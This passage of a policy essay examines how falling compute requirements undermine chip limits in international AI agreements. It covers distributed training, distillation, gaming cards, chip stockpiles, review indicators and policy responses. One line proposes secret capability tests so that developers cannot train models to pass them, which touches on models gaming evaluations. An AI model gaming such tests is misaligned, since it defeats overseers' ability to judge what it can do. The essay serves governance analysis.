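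Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a method, *DiLoCo* (2023), that exchanges updates much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites in the example work for 5,000 seconds and wait for 160, losing about 3 per cent of their time. The researchers reported that DiLoCo matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, but they tested small models on eight groups of chips.

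The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, across three continents. The run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train on 1 trillion tokens. It showed that the method works outside a laboratory, and it would have needed approval under Scher and colleagues' lower threshold of 10²² FLOP. But it was a sixteenth of the size they would ban and far smaller than the leading runs of its time. Nobody has publicly shown that a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would work well over ordinary connections.

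Scher and Thiergart suggest a countermeasure that relies on distributed training still needing some communication. Inspectors would limit how fast data could enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips, but allow fast connections inside it. The group could still answer users, because text requires little data. Writing 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, would take 0.4 megabytes per second. At that rate, sending one 200-gigabyte training update would take almost six days. Operators could compress their updates, so inspectors would need a wide margin, but they would not have to read anyone's code.

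### Distillation and gaming cards

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an existing open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems with worked answers from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics.

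That compute figure is misleading on its own because it leaves out the open model's original training. Alibaba had trained the model on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 350,000 times as much. Distillation lets a follower skip work that somebody else has already done. It therefore does much more to undermine a limit meant to stop an existing ability from spreading than a limit meant to stop anyone from creating a new one.

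Counting chips cannot prevent distillation, but companies can watch for customers who collect answers in bulk. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the accusation. If the accusation is roughly right, a company can detect collection on this scale, but perhaps only after much of it has happened.

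Gaming cards are today's closest equivalent of the uncontrolled workstation. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis of AI agreements and say further research is needed to establish whether they could be used for a violation. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in 2025 at $2,000, has roughly a fifth of an H100's training speed and 32 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. Adding up training speed alone, about 14,000 of them equal 2,900 H100s and would have cost $28 million at that price, less than a third of what the H100s cost.

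GAO's clusters make this calculation worrying, but they also show that it exaggerates. The cards lack the fast links that join AI chips, so they would lose much of their speed in a large run, and they would use more than twice the electricity. A purchase of 14,000 would also attract attention, though a state could spread it among many buyers. The obstacles to running a finished model are much smaller. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models able to run on a single gaming card matched the abilities of the leading models within about a year.

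### Why large stocks still matter

Large stocks of chips still matter to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better algorithms. An access effect lets more people reach a given level of capability, and a performance effect lets those with the most compute reach a higher one. They expect the largest investors in compute to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

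Research also takes many chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, and that most of it went to research and experiments rather than to the final training of released models or to serving users. A rival that copied only the final training run would save most of this cost, but it would have trouble making new discoveries.

Deployment also depends on the number of chips a state has. For a model with 100 billion parameters, an H100 at 40 per cent of peak speed could in theory generate about 2,000 tokens a second. If each copy of the model generates 50 tokens a second, 2,900 chips could run about 116,000 copies and 290,000 chips could run 11.6 million. Real systems are less efficient, but the larger stock would still run about 100 times as many copies. A cap on chips can therefore keep a state from running millions of copies even when it can't stop the state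 from obtaining the model.

Whether continued demand for an input shows that it is still a bottleneck depends on the danger. Goodman and colleagues noted in 1995 that weapons laboratories still bought the most powerful computers available, mainly to make warheads safer and to replace live tests. By then, the computing needed to design a working bomb could no longer be controlled. Similarly, AI companies' demand for more chips is good evidence that chips bring an advantage over competitors, but we can infer little from it about the fewest chips needed to train a model that could help with a biological weapon. An agreement that preserves a balance between rivals could therefore outlast one that prevents anyone from gaining a specific ability.

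### What to review

In 1992, Harvey proposed asking whether a buyer could get an item elsewhere, how widespread the technology was and how many suppliers there were. Those questions would reveal new producers but could miss a fall in how much of the item was needed. Goodman and colleagues recommended listing the military applications that justified the controls and deleting each one once somebody showed that uncontrolled computers could run it at a reasonable cost. An AI agreement could keep a similar list of dangerous abilities, with secret tests so that developers could not train models to pass them.

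| Indicator | What a change would show | Response to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms and countries making advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory | New producers, as in China, are ending the scarcity | Bring the new plants into the count |
| Extra price that black-market buyers pay for restricted chips | A fall could mean more leakage or less demand | Audit the register |
| Largest model trained over slow connections, and the speed lost | Small sites can replace large ones | Monitor smaller groups of chips and restrict their links |
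| Best model trained on gaming cards or other unregistered chips | The register covers the wrong hardware | Widen the definition of an AI chip |
| Least compute that reproduces each ability on the list | Each violation needs fewer chips | Lower the limit |
| Compute in the largest known training runs | If it stops growing, a large stock brings less advantage | Reconsider whether the limit is worth its cost |

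The fifth indicator matters most for a limit on training and is the hardest to measure. Public results give only an upper bound on the compute needed, because a laboratory may have found a method that uses less and kept it secret.

Goodman and colleagues wanted a review at least every twelve months, at a time when the threshold was doubling each year. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it halves in less than eight months. If it falls 16-fold a year, it halves every three months, and a yearly review would leave the limit up to 16 times too high. Ordinary treaty amendments take much longer. Scher and colleagues would let a small council change the rules, since fewer members can act faster. The council would initially include just the United States and China, but either could block a change. A safer design might lower the limit on a fixed schedule unless both countries agree to stop.

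### How to respond

The simplest response is to lower the limit so that the same model stays forbidden. If the compute needed to train that model falls threefold each year, a ban that starts at 10²⁷ FLOP must drop to 10²⁵ FLOP after 4.2 years. Each cut extends the rule to more owners who have done nothing wrong and to smaller sites that are harder to find. Eventually the rule would cover university laboratories and perhaps home computers, and inspectors would again have to track dispersed components.

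Before then, the parties could move the control point by adding memory, network equipment or gaming cards to the register, although each addition would cover more ordinary commerce. Scher and colleagues would also restrict methods, allowing developers of medium-sized models to use only approved techniques and treating an unfamiliar one as evidence of forbidden research. This addresses the falling need for compute more directly than counting more chips would. But inspectors would have to read code, which governments and companies will resist, and the restrictions would hold back useful research as well as dangerous research.

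The remaining option is to stop relying on the limit. When GAO concluded in 2000 that the computer controls no longer worked, it recommended that the Defense Department determine which countermeasures it needed against rivals who had the computing power despite the controls. For AI, these could include repairing vulnerable software before an attacker's model finds the flaws, and checking orders for synthetic DNA. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that the leading developers' head start gives society time to prepare such defences. Governments would have to begin while the limit still worked, because these defences could easily take longer to build than the one to four years in the table above.
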